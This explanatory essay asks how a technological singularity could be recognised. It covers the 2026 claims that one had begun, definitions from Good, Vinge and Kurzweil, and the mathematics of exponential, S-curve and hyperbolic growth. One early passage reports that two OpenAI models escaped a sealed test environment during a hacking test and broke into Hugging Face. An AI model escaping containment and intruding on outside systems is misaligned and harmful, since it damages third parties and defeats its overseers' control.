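# Recognising a technological singularity when progress accelerates smoothly

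## What is a technological singularity, and who says it has begun?

A technological singularity is a supposed transition after which machine intelligence drives progress so fast that people can no longer predict or follow it. In 1958 Stanislaw Ulam published a recollection of a conversation with his colleague, the mathematician John von Neumann, about whether accelerating technology was approaching a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. EBSCO's reference entry *Technological singularity* dates the word to 1958 and attributes it to von Neumann, although he had died the year before. For decades afterwards the subject belonged mostly to science fiction and futurism. In 2026 the leaders of several large technology companies announced that the singularity had started.

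Claims that a technological singularity has begun are hard to check because people usually picture it as a break in history, and most measures of technical progress rise without a visible break. The people who made these claims also did not agree on how to check them.

### The claims and denials of 2026

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on the *Relentless* podcast on 25 July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped their sealed test environment during an internal test of hacking skill, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who later became its rival, had said in January that the singularity was under way. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Musk repeated the claim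 in reply to a post about the breach and other recent advances.

ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained the claim as being about technology that can improve itself. Altman was less specific, saying this was the moment that colleagues used to talk about, not very seriously, at the lunch table. By December, Altman was placing the singularity in the near future. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near and AI labs need* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, on a podcast released on 6 December, Altman agreed with "the SF crowd" that "we are on the eve of the singularity".

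In *Welcome to the singularity*, Kahn (2026) quotes an August letter in which Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told investors that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January. Their evidence was that new sign-ups to Stripe had risen 50% in a year, the company's largest jump, and that the median new customer of 2026 earned 50% more than the median new customer of 2025 had at the same stage. This is a large business boom, but cheap AI tools that let one person run a company would also produce it. Kahn cites an analysis of US census data in which one-person firms multiplied while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat.

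Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most careful case, in a lecture to economists, bankers and officials at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok on 17 October (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). By Clark's test, a singularity has begun when AI speeds up scientific and technical progress so much that people struggle to keep up. Clark pointed to AI solutions of long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely. Most of this shows that AI can do frontier science, not that science as a whole is moving faster, and Clark placed the general speed-up in "the coming years". Mathematics already comes closer to passing the test. In October, Kahn reports, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated papers on more than 370 open problems at once, and mathematicians expected to need months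 or even years to work through the proofs.

Those who deny that a singularity has begun use different criteria. In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney argue that the term has a precise meaning: a system repeatedly improves itself, and machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence. They find that neither has happened. A language model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets, stay fixed while the model runs, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. Making a better model takes a new training run, which people start. Riemer and Peter also argue that human and machine intelligence cannot be ranked on the same scale, so it makes no sense to say that one exceeds the other.

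Riemer and Peter's second argument is stronger than they need, because if the comparison makes no sense, no future machine could pass the test either, and their denial would hold whatever happened. Their first argument is better, though its requirement is odd. AI can improve AI if one model does the research that produces the next, even if no model edits its own weights while running. The open question is how much of that research people still do.

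Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would involve losing control of an AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself. The models in the Hugging Face incident were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Clark told the same Bangkok meetings that AI remained under human control, according to the Chinese news service Cailian Press (财联社) in *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026). He and Jackson could therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the singularity had begun.

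Some of the disagreement was about facts. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the computer scientist Jon Crowcroft attributed the breach to incompetent network security and saw only tedious, amateurish automation in the logs. In *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, van Rooyen (2026) reported that two South African experts agreed on the test but reached different conclusions.

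### Three meanings of the word

These tests draw on three older ideas. Clark cites the same Vernor Vinge essay as Riemer and Peter, but takes something different from it.

The oldest of the three is a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems at a rising pace. The British statistician I. J. Good described it in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* and called it an intelligence explosion. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still.

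Machines designing better machines would not by itself guarantee an intelligence explosion, though Good thought one would unquestionably follow. Suppose the first machine-designed generation gains 10 points on some scale of ability, and each later generation gains half as much as the one before: 5 points, then 2.5, and so on. The machines keep improving their successors for ever, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. The economist Anton Korinek, in slides on the Bank of England's website, more cautiously describes self-improvement as a tipping point beyond which accelerating progress "may" occur.

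An observer looking for Good's singularity would therefore need to see two things. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces its successors and people contribute less and less. The second is that the gains from each generation to the next stay the same or grow, or that generations arrive at shorter intervals. Faster progress in AI could also come from more money and chips, so the observer would have to know how the laboratories were doing their research. Superhuman machines would not be proof either. In Built In's *What Is Technological Singularity?*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh suggests that superintelligence may come from human "sweat and ingenuity", without a singularity.

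Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, moved the emphasis to what people can foresee. The 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* keeps Good's loop, in which minds greater than human drive progress, including the creation of still greater minds on a shorter time scale. Vinge called the event a singularity because beyond it "our models must be discarded". Vinge had noticed that science fiction writers who tried to extrapolate honestly kept reaching a point they could not see past, because they could not write convincingly about characters far cleverer than themselves. Vinge still gave a range of dates, saying it would be surprising if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

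To recognise a singularity in Vinge's sense, an observer would have to see forecasting fail. Some failure is normal, because nobody in 1900 could describe the year 2000. The sign would be a shrinking range, in which forecasters who used to do tolerably well five years ahead now did badly at one. Altman described a similar difficulty in December. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports that Altman found it hard to have any strong intuition about what models much smarter than people could do, and could make no confident prediction about 2029. That is one person's account, and people can be unsure for many reasons. A proper test needs a record of dated forecasts, and nobody can score a forecast until its date has passed, so recognition would tend to come late.

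Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, popularised the word in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. He defines the singularity as a period in which technological change becomes so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He bases this on a supposed law of accelerating returns, under which each technology helps to build the next and capability grows exponentially. He predicted that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that people would merge with their machines around 2045, which would free them from the limits of biological bodies and brains.

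An observer would look for this singularity in how people live and whether they are still biological in the ordinary sense. Nothing in 2026 comes close to that standard. This meaning can be checked against a calendar, but the date does not come from any break in the curve. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes Kurzweil's version as an unmistakable break, but Kurzweil's own position was subtler. He held that growth rates stay finite with no mathematical discontinuity, and that the change looks like a rupture only from the limited standpoint of people today. The date is 2045, the year in which Kurzweil expected newly created machine intelligence to exceed all human intelligence of 2005 a billionfold. That threshold is a round number, and the curve looks the same at half a billion.

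### Growth rates and the charts that show them

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same proportion in each unit of time. Korinek gives the example of the computing power that developers use to train leading AI models, which has grown more than fourfold a year. The table shows a quantity that starts at 1 and grows exactly fourfold each year.

| Year | Level | Absolute change in the year | Relative change in the year | Doublings since the start |
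|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | +3 | +300% | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | +12 | +300% | 4 |
| 3 | 64 | +48 | +300% | 6 |
| 4 | 256 | +192 | +300% | 8 |
| 5 | 1,024 | +768 | +300% | 10 |

When a quantity grows fourfold each year, its absolute change, measured in fixed units, gets larger every year, while its relative change, measured as a proportion of the present level, stays at 300%. The doubling time therefore stays constant too. It equals the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor, which is six months for fourfold growth. At Korinek's figure of 2.5-fold a year, the efficiency of language-model algorithms doubles about every nine months. An investment that earns 10% a year doubles in a little over seven years.

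Whether such a quantity is accelerating depends on the measure. The amount it gains each year keeps increasing, but its percentage growth rate stays constant. The two measures can even move in opposite directions. If growth in year 6 dropped from 300% to 100%, the level would still rise by 1,024, more than in any earlier year.

The choice of chart determines which of the two a reader sees. On a linear axis, equal distances represent equal amounts. Drawn at one millimetre per unit, the curve in the table is 16 millimetres high in year 2 and just over a metre high in year 5, and it seems to lie flat before turning sharply upwards. If the curve continues to year 8, it reaches 65 metres, and to anyone standing far enough back to see all of it, year 5 looks like part of the flat section. The writer Kevin Kelly based an argument against the singularity on this property.

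On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the plotted height follows the last column of the table and the curve becomes a straight line. A real change in the relative rate appears as a bend, which makes a logarithmic chart better for detecting a change of pace. It is a poor guide to consequences, because a city, a power grid or a labour market has to absorb the absolute amounts.

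In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay, Altman describes exponential progress as "one smooth curve" that appears vertical when one looks ahead and flat when one looks back. On his account, the singularity happens bit by bit, and wonders become routine.

### Crossing a horizon without noticing

The same essay opens with a different image: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Clark's lecture in Bangkok was titled *Inside the Event Horizon*. The phrase comes from the physics of black holes, where it means the boundary of the region from which nothing, including light, can escape. The singularity lies further in, where, according to general relativity, the curvature of space and time grows without limit and the theory can no longer be used to make predictions.

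In standard general relativity, someone who falls freely through a black hole's horizon notices nothing special there. The horizon has no material surface, and its position depends on which light rays will eventually escape over the whole future of the region, which no instrument on board could measure at the moment of crossing. The traveller can feel tidal stretching, the difference in gravity between head and feet, but it is slight at the horizon of a large black hole. For the one at the centre of the Milky Way, which has about four million times the mass of the Sun, the difference is roughly a ten-thousandth of the gravity at the Earth's surface. Some physicists have proposed, departing from the standard theory, that quantum effects would burn the traveller up at the horizon. A distant observer never sees the crossing, because the traveller's signals arrive ever more slowly and fade.

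The image of an event horizon supports people who think that the singularity has begun. If a traveller can cross a point of no return without feeling anything, then the ordinariness of daily life in 2026 is no evidence that the world has not crossed one. The image also reconciles two of Altman's remarks. A traveller passes the horizon before reaching the singularity, so "past the event horizon" in 2025 is consistent with "on the eve of the singularity" in December 2026, and only the July remark doesn't fit.

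But by the same reasoning, daily experience cannot support the claim either, because a traveller who has not crossed the horizon also feels nothing. Physicists can instead calculate the radius of a non-spinning black hole's horizon in advance from its mass, but nobody has a comparable equation for technology. Nor did Altman or Clark identify what can no longer be undone, and a date in 2025 or 2026 would be a horizon only if something became irreversible then. Vinge's wall is an even looser analogy, because it marks the limit of what a person can foresee and moves forward as that person does.

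Sanders notes that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold and no set date. A threshold here means a level or date at which something important changes in kind, whether or not the curve shows a break there. Progress may follow a smooth curve, with people noticing nothing unusual as they pass any given point. The shape of the curve might still mark the transition if growth is faster than exponential. Otherwise, people have to identify it by something outside the curve: the technology's effects on the world, a comparison with what people once expected, or a line they agree on beforehand.

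## Does a smooth exponential curve have a special point?

A curve that stays exponential has the same shape at every point. In 2006 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, used this fact to argue against the idea of a singularity in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his website The Technium.

Kelly objected to placing the singularity where a rising curve seems to become vertical, and called such a singularity "a traveling mirage". On a linear axis, the steep part is always at the right-hand edge, and it looks flat once the chart is extended far enough. People living during exponential growth will therefore always see a singularity just ahead of them, as their grandparents did.

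### The same picture from every date

The mathematics is short. Let f(t) = Ae^(kt), where A is the level at time zero and k is the relative growth rate. Then

f(t + s) = Ae^(k(t + s)) = e^(ks) f(t).

Moving s years along the curve multiplies every value by the same number, e^(ks). Anyone who shrinks the vertical axis by that number gets the original curve back. To find what an observer at date T sees, divide a past level by the present one:

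f(T − u) / f(T) = e^(−ku).

On an exponential curve, the level u years ago, as a share of today's level, depends only on u and the growth rate k, not on today's date T. Observers in every century therefore get the same chart when they plot past levels as a share of their own.

Suppose a quantity equals 1 in 2010 and doubles every year. Three people chart its previous ten years, one in 2020, one in 2030 and one in 2040, and each scales the chart so that the current level spans the full height of the page.

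| Years before the chart ends | Level, chart ending 2020 | Level, chart ending 2030 | Level, chart ending 2040 | Height on all three charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32 | 32,768 | 33,554,432 | 3.1% |
| 3 | 128 | 131,072 | 134,217,728 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 256 | 262,144 | 268,435,456 | 25% |
| 1 | 512 | 524,288 | 536,870,912 | 50% |
| 0 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 1,073,741,824 | 100% |

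The three charts are identical. The line stays near the bottom for five years, then makes half of its climb in the final year. If the page is square, the line reaches the right edge at about 82 degrees to the horizontal, whatever date the chart ends on. The slope there is finite, not infinite as Kelly wrote, but on a chart of the last hundred years the angle would be above 89 degrees, which nobody could tell from vertical by eye.

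Philip Winston drew a version of this that Kelly later added to the essay. Winston kept the start of the chart fixed and moved the end. In the first of four panels, the curve looks vertical after 30 years. Extending the chart by ten years flattens the curve at that point and makes it look vertical at the new edge, and each further extension does the same. The last panel uses a logarithmic vertical axis, on which every point looks the same. The picture's advantage over the table is that the old high point stays in view as it sinks. With yearly doubling, the 2020 value is at about a thousandth of the chart's height when the chart ends in 2030, and about a millionth when it ends in 2040.

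In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil writes that technology is beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and after which it turns explosive. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who reviewed the book, replied in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that the knee's position depends on the vertical scale of the graph. He plotted one exponential four times with different scales, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7. Modis allowed that an observer could define the knee as a level that most people would call high, but that level would be a matter of judgement rather than a property of the curve.

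Exponential growth can be slow. On the blog of Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), the computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out that a savings account paying 1% interest grows exponentially but never makes its owner suddenly and unimaginably rich. The account doubles about every 70 years, so a chart of its last 700 years would match the charts in the table.

Kelly's argument is therefore sound for exponential curves. No date on such a curve stands out by its relative growth rate, because that rate is k everywhere. Absolute growth doesn't single out a date either, because every year's gain is the largest so far. The argument depends on k staying the same, since among continuous curves that stay above zero, only exponentials have a constant relative growth rate. If k rises or falls, the charts drawn in 2020 and 2030 will differ, and someone who compares them can find out when k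 changed.

### The "Countdown to Singularity" chart

Kelly's essay also attacks a particular chart from Kurzweil's book, and here the mathematics is different.

Kurzweil took a list of major events from the origin of life to the personal computer. On logarithmic axes, he plotted how many years ago each event happened (horizontal) and how many years passed before the next one (vertical). Two billion years separate the origin of life from the first complex cells, and fourteen years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present. Kurzweil took this as evidence of one continuous acceleration that began in biology and continues in technology. To show that the line did not depend on his own choice of events, he redrew it from fifteen lists by different people and institutions, and then from 28 "canonical milestones"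 that Modis had made by grouping the events on those lists.

Kurzweil's line for the time between major inventions stops some decades before the present. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), the blogger Kevin Drum, who otherwise agreed with Kurzweil about the prospects for AI, extended the line to the previous month. On the extended line, major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart. Drum asked why, in that case, the singularity was still forty years away.

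The absurd result comes from the horizontal axis. On a logarithmic axis, the step from 100 years ago to 10 years ago is as long as the step from 10 years ago to one, or from one year ago to five weeks ago. The present is zero years ago, and zero has no logarithm, so the axis can run on for ever without reaching it. All the while the line keeps falling, through gaps of years, weeks and seconds. It would do this whichever date the person drawing the chart had chosen as the present. Kelly imagined Benjamin Franklin drawing the chart in 1800 and concluding that the singularity was happening right then. (Franklin had died in 1790, but the point stands.)

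*Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) lists dates that can be used to check this. For each milestone from classical Greece to modern physics, the gap before the next one is between about 40% and 65% of the milestone's age in 2000. Someone in 1800 who expected the gap to be half the milestone's age would have predicted a new milestone within a dozen years of the industrial revolution, which Modis puts at about 1777, so it would already have been overdue. The next milestone on Modis's list, modern physics, came 123 years after the industrial revolution. Extending the line would have failed in 1800 in the same way it failed for Drum.

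Kelly is wrong, though, to call the chart's straight line exponential growth straightened by two logarithmic axes. An exponential is straight when only the vertical axis is logarithmic. A straight line on two logarithmic axes is a power law, y = Cx^p, because taking logarithms gives log y = log C + p log x. In this chart, x is the time before the present, y is the gap to the next event, and p is close to 1, so the gap is a roughly fixed fraction of x. Each time x halves, the pace of events doubles. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the doubling time shrinks towards zero, and unlike exponential growth it singles out a date.

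Kurzweil also calls the trend exponential, which is accurate in one sense. The gaps shrink exponentially from one milestone to the next, since each is a roughly constant fraction of the one before. But gaps of 100 years, 50, 25 and so on never total more than 200 years, so the milestones converge on a definite date.

The position of that point need not depend on when the chart was made. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted a hyperbola to Modis's milestones and let the fit determine the end date. The best fit had about 2/(2029 − t) milestones a year, where t is the calendar year, so the rate becomes infinite in 2029. Korotayev takes this as a sign that the pace will begin to slow around then. The date is partly uncertain because it depends almost entirely on the last few milestones, whose importance is hardest to judge. For an event a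 million years old, it makes almost no difference whether the end date is 2000 or 2029.

### Modis's objections and the case for S-curves

Modis had collected the milestones himself, and his objections begin with them. Kurzweil's fifteen lists were far from independent. One consisted of Modis's own guesses, and another had reached him without dates, which he added. He consulted the remaining lists for both. One list came from a biology professor's online class assignment. Only one, Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", covered the whole span from the Big Bang to the present with dates. The fifteenth, which Kurzweil added, was an average Modis had made of thirteen of the others.

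Modis also objected to R², which Kurzweil prints beside his exponential fits to show how good they are. R² measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so a steep straight line and a nearly level one have an R² of exactly 1, even though neither is a useful description of the other. Modis preferred measures that add up the distances between the curve and the data.

Six years later Modis raised a more basic doubt about the milestones. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether anybody would think so in a thousand years. People remember more of the recent past than of the distant past, and he suggested that this alone could explain why the milestones crowd together near the present. If so, the chart would look the same whenever someone drew it, as Kelly claimed, but because of human memory rather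 than the shape of an exponential.

His main case against Kurzweil is that exponential growth never lasts. A population of rabbits in a fenced field grows in proportion to the number of rabbits already there and also to the room that remains. This gives the logistic or S-curve,

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))),

where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and α sets the steepness. The relative growth rate is α(1 − X/M). Far below the ceiling this is nearly constant, and the curve passes for an exponential. By the time the quantity reaches 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% too high, and Modis thinks most people would see the difference. In the United States, total oil production since 1859 fitted an exponential well until 1951, and then fell further and further below it.

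An S-curve does have a special point, its midpoint t₀, where the quantity is halfway to its ceiling and absolute growth is fastest. Someone who knew that technology followed such a curve could say where on it the present lies. But growth slows after the midpoint, so t₀ would mark the end of the acceleration that Kurzweil expected to lead to a singularity.

Modis assumed that all his milestones were equally important, so shorter gaps between them meant faster change. He compared the two shapes by fitting an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that describes the growth rate of an S-curve. The exponential fit put the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with infinitely many by about 2023. The S-curve fit put the next two in 2033 and 2078. In an update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reported that the milestones due by 2018 had not appeared.

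Modis later added AI as a milestone, dated to 2023, in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), which uses a shorter list that begins with the domestication of fire. AI arrived 28 years after the internet, whereas the exponential fit had predicted a gap of 14 years and the S-curve 38. The S-curve was slightly closer, but neither was accurate. Modis concludes that change is now near its peak and expects the next milestone around 2050. His table offers limited support for this conclusion, because its shortest gap is the 28 years between the internet and AI.

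The early part of an S-curve gives very little information about its ceiling. From twentieth-century data, for example, Modis estimated that the world's population would eventually reach about 9 billion. When he fitted the same kind of curve to figures since the time of Christ, the ceiling came out at 1.75 trillion, almost two hundred times higher. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) argues that every exponential must end, but not necessarily when someone analyses it. Its examples include official forecasters who predicted year after year that solar power would level off, while installations kept growing. An observer in the middle of smooth growth cannot use the midpoint of an S-curve to find their place, because they can identify the midpoint only once growth has begun to slow.

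### Kurzweil's reply

In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, published in May 2006, Kurzweil agreed with Kelly that exponential growth is smooth and continuous and looks the same everywhere, and that the singularity is not a discrete event. He meant the word "singularity" to suggest a black hole's event horizon, where nothing becomes infinite, so "discussions of infinity are not relevant".

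He called Drum's extension of the chart "utterly invalid" because, as explained above, a line can't be extended into the future along a logarithmic axis of past time. The chart was meant only to show that acceleration had occurred. A forecast needs a linear axis for time and a logarithmic one for the quantity, as well as evidence that the technologies behind the trend can keep it going without levelling off. This is a fair answer to Drum, but it means that the countdown chart, despite its title, has no bearing on when a singularity will happen.

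Kurzweil then made the argument that matters most for Kelly's case. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 in a year, and then to 40,000 and 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 20, 40 and 80 million. The two stretches have the same shape on a logarithmic chart, with three doublings in each, but the first added 70,000 nodes and the second added 70 million. Kurzweil wrote that the second transformed the world far more profoundly.

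The example shows that equal doublings can have unequal effects. The number of nodes may not have caused the difference, because by the second stretch the network also carried the World Wide Web, a new invention that gave ordinary people a reason to connect. Kurzweil wrote that there is "a point" at which smooth growth transforms the world, but he did not say which doubling that was.

For computing power, he estimated that a machine would need between 10^14 and 10^16 calculations per second to reproduce the functions of a human brain. That range comes from the study of brains. Computing power grows at the same relative rate within it as in any other range, so anything important that happened there would be due to what the machines could then do.

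In a 2013 article for Mother Jones, Drum, who had made fun of the countdown chart in 2005, compared the growth of computing to the filling of Lake Michigan. He chose that lake, ConservativeHome explains, because its volume in fluid ounces matches the brain's processing power in calculations per second. The water starts in 1940 and doubles at a steady rate. By 2010 there are a few inches here and there, and by 2025 the lake is full. The year 2025 stands out because of the lake's size, and someone who had measured the lake could have worked out the date decades earlier. Drum admitted that raw speed does not amount to intelligence, so matching the brain's processing power might still be the wrong milestone.

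Kelly's argument does not rule out a threshold of this kind. It rules out using the relative growth rate to date a singularity, but it gives no reason to think that every doubling matters equally. When Kelly reissued the essay on Substack in early 2026, a reader objected that the argument worked for rates of change, but that in a phase transition, such as water freezing, the rules change abruptly while the underlying quantity changes smoothly. The respondent, evidently Kelly, agreed, admitted conflating the phase transition with the intelligence explosion that was supposed to cause it, and accepted that such a transition could come "any day now".

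### Altman's smooth curve

Altman's 2025 essay describes progress as "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This is the best-known modern statement of the view, and it makes the same geometric argument as Kelly. A quantity that doubles every year will be 32 times today's level in five years, and was about 3% of today's level five years ago. Altman asks readers to compare how crazy a forecast of something close to human-level AI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with how those five years actually felt.

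Kelly and Altman considered the same curve, but Kelly concluded that the singularity is a mirage, and Altman that it is happening bit by bit. The curve doesn't support one conclusion over the other, because it also looked vertical ahead and flat behind in 1950, if growth was exponential then. Altman's claim that the "takeoff has started" therefore needs separate evidence, and he offers some. He reports that scientists say AI has made them two or three times as productive, and he describes the use of AI tools to build better AI as a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement. If AI one day lets researchers do ten years' work in one, as he suggests it may, the growth rate k will rise, and progress will no longer follow a single exponential.

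## Would faster-than-exponential growth give itself away?

If the relative growth rate rises, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and anyone who keeps records can see this. Kelly's argument that every point on the curve looks alike no longer applies. The simplest case is hyperbolic growth, whose formula reaches infinity at a finite date. If technology grew this way, people could in principle work out the date decades ahead. World population grew this way for about three centuries, and the best-known formula for it reaches infinity in November 2026.

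### How the growth rate reveals the time left

In exponential growth, the yearly gain in a quantity x is proportional to x. Suppose that it is proportional to the square of x instead:

dx/dt = kx².

A quantity twice as large then gains four times as much each year, so its relative growth rate is twice as high. Dividing both sides by x² gives an equation for 1/x, which falls by the same amount every year:

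d(1/x)/dt = −k.

Anything that falls steadily reaches zero on a definite date. If T is that date, then 1/x = k(T − t), and

x = 1 / (k(T − t)).

As t approaches T, x grows without limit. Its relative growth rate is kx, which equals 1/(T − t). Growth of 2.5% a year therefore means that T is 40 years away, and growth of 10% a year means that it is 10 years away.

The quantity doubles each time the remaining time halves. With 40 years to go, the next doubling takes 20 years, and the following ones take 10, 5 and 2.5 years. The table compares this with an exponential that starts at the same level and growth rate.

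| Years left | Hyperbola: level | Hyperbola: growth rate per year | Hyperbola: time to next doubling | Exponential: level | Exponential: time to next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 2.5% | 20 years | 1 | 27.7 years |
| 20 | 2 | 5% | 10 years | 1.65 | 27.7 years |
| 10 | 4 | 10% | 5 years | 2.12 | 27.7 years |
| 5 | 8 | 20% | 2.5 years | 2.40 | 27.7 years |
| 2.5 | 16 | 40% | 1.25 years | 2.55 | 27.7 years |

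The exponential always grows at 2.5% a year, so its growth rate can't be used to work out any date. But the two curves are hard to tell apart at first. After ten years, a quarter of the time before the hyperbola becomes infinite, it is only 4% higher than the exponential, and historical estimates of population or output are rarely that accurate.

Calculating the date of the singularity from the growth rate also requires knowing the exponent. If growth follows dx/dt = kx^(1+a), the relative growth rate is 1/(a(T − t)), where T is the date of the singularity. Growth of 5% a year then puts the singularity 20 years away if a = 1, as above, and 40 years away if a = 0.5.

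Even a perfect hyperbola has no special point before T, the date at which it becomes infinite. Someone with 40 years to go who charts the last 40 years will draw the same curve as someone with 4 years to go who charts the last 4, if each scales the chart to its present height. People can therefore use a hyperbola to work out when the present pattern must end, but not to identify a date on which a singularity begins.

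### The doomsday formula of 1960

On 4 November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a paper in *Science* called *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, which produces an S-curve. The three argued that people differ from fruit flies in a milk bottle because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at keeping its members alive. Growth per head would then rise with numbers. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population covering nearly two thousand years and obtained

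N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the hyperbola derived above. The typical error was about 7%, which is small for data that include guesses about the Roman Empire.

The formula's date had a margin of 5.5 years either way. Von Foerster chose 13 November 2026 from within that range, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the choice was a joke because 13 November was his birthday. In 1960 the population was doubling about every 30 years. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the formula required this to fall to five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

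Accounts of when the population left this curve differ by almost forty years. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates the departure to a few years after 1960, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says the gap became evident in the late 1970s. Yet Umpleby's 1987 article was called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still ahead in 1994. Most of the disagreement disappears once population size is separated from growth rate. In the table, the formula's figures follow from the equation above, and the actual figures are rounded.

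| Year | Population, formula | Population, actual | Growth rate, formula | Growth rate, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 3.0 billion | 3.3 billion | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1985 | 4.4 billion | 4.9 billion | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1995 | 5.8 billion | 5.7 billion | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 2005 | 8.4 billion | 6.6 billion | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 14.4% | 1.0% |

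The growth rate peaked in the 1960s and fell below the formula's in the mid-1970s. The population stayed above the curve for another two decades because its growth in the 1960s had outpaced the formula. Someone who checked only the population in 1990 would have concluded that doomsday was on schedule, even though the growth rate had been below the formula's for some fifteen years.

The formula had failed long before 13 November 2026, so the day itself added no evidence. No population can be infinite, so the formula was bound to fail at some point before T. Demographers objected at once that the doubling time could not shrink below the nine months a pregnancy takes, according to a report from *Science* excerpted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). Growth slowed long before it reached that limit. Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster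 had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, thinks that critics who treat it as a failed forecast miss its purpose (*Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, 2026). According to him, von Foerster meant to show how hopeless it is to extend a fixed model of a system that can adapt, and wanted people to control population growth before the planet's limits did. The paper does end with a proposal for such a control. On this reading, the date was useful as a deadline because something had to change before 2026, though the formula could not show what would change or how soon. The published margin of 5.5 years measured how precisely the data fixed the date if the pattern continued, and did not include the chance that the pattern would stop.

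The fit to the distant past was also less secure than it seemed. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Elizabeth I of England, using the evidence available in her time, could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years, and Napoleon to within 30. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) used newer estimates that go back to 10,000 BCE and found that the hyperbola fits only from about 1700 to 2000. Population grew roughly exponentially until 3000 BCE, then somewhat faster than exponentially. Around 1693 the yearly increase quadrupled, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The curve that fits the data before 1700 reaches infinity in 3130, and the one that fits the next three centuries does so in 2030. If these figures are right, a prediction based on the evidence in Elizabeth's time would have missed 2030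 by more than a thousand years, because the growth that leads to that date had not started.

### One accelerating curve or a series of steps

Economic output followed a similar pattern and presents the same difficulty. *A Compact Mathematical Model* finds that world output from 1 to 1973 CE followed a hyperbola with a squared denominator, C/(T − t)², where C is a constant. This is the case a = 0.5, so the time left is twice the inverse of the growth rate. Between 1950 and 1973 the world economy grew by nearly 5% a year. In the early 1960s, that rate would have implied about 40 years left, with output becoming infinite shortly after 2000. Growth instead slowed to around 3% a year.

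In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, fitted the same history, using estimates of world output over two million years, with a few exponential growth modes, each replacing a slower one. While people lived by hunting, the economy doubled about every quarter of a million years. Farming cut the doubling time to about 900 years, and industry cut it to about 15 years in recent decades. Hanson thought this pattern weakly suggested that another mode would begin within a century. If the next jump in the growth rate were similar in size to the earlier ones, the economy would then double every three weeks to three months.

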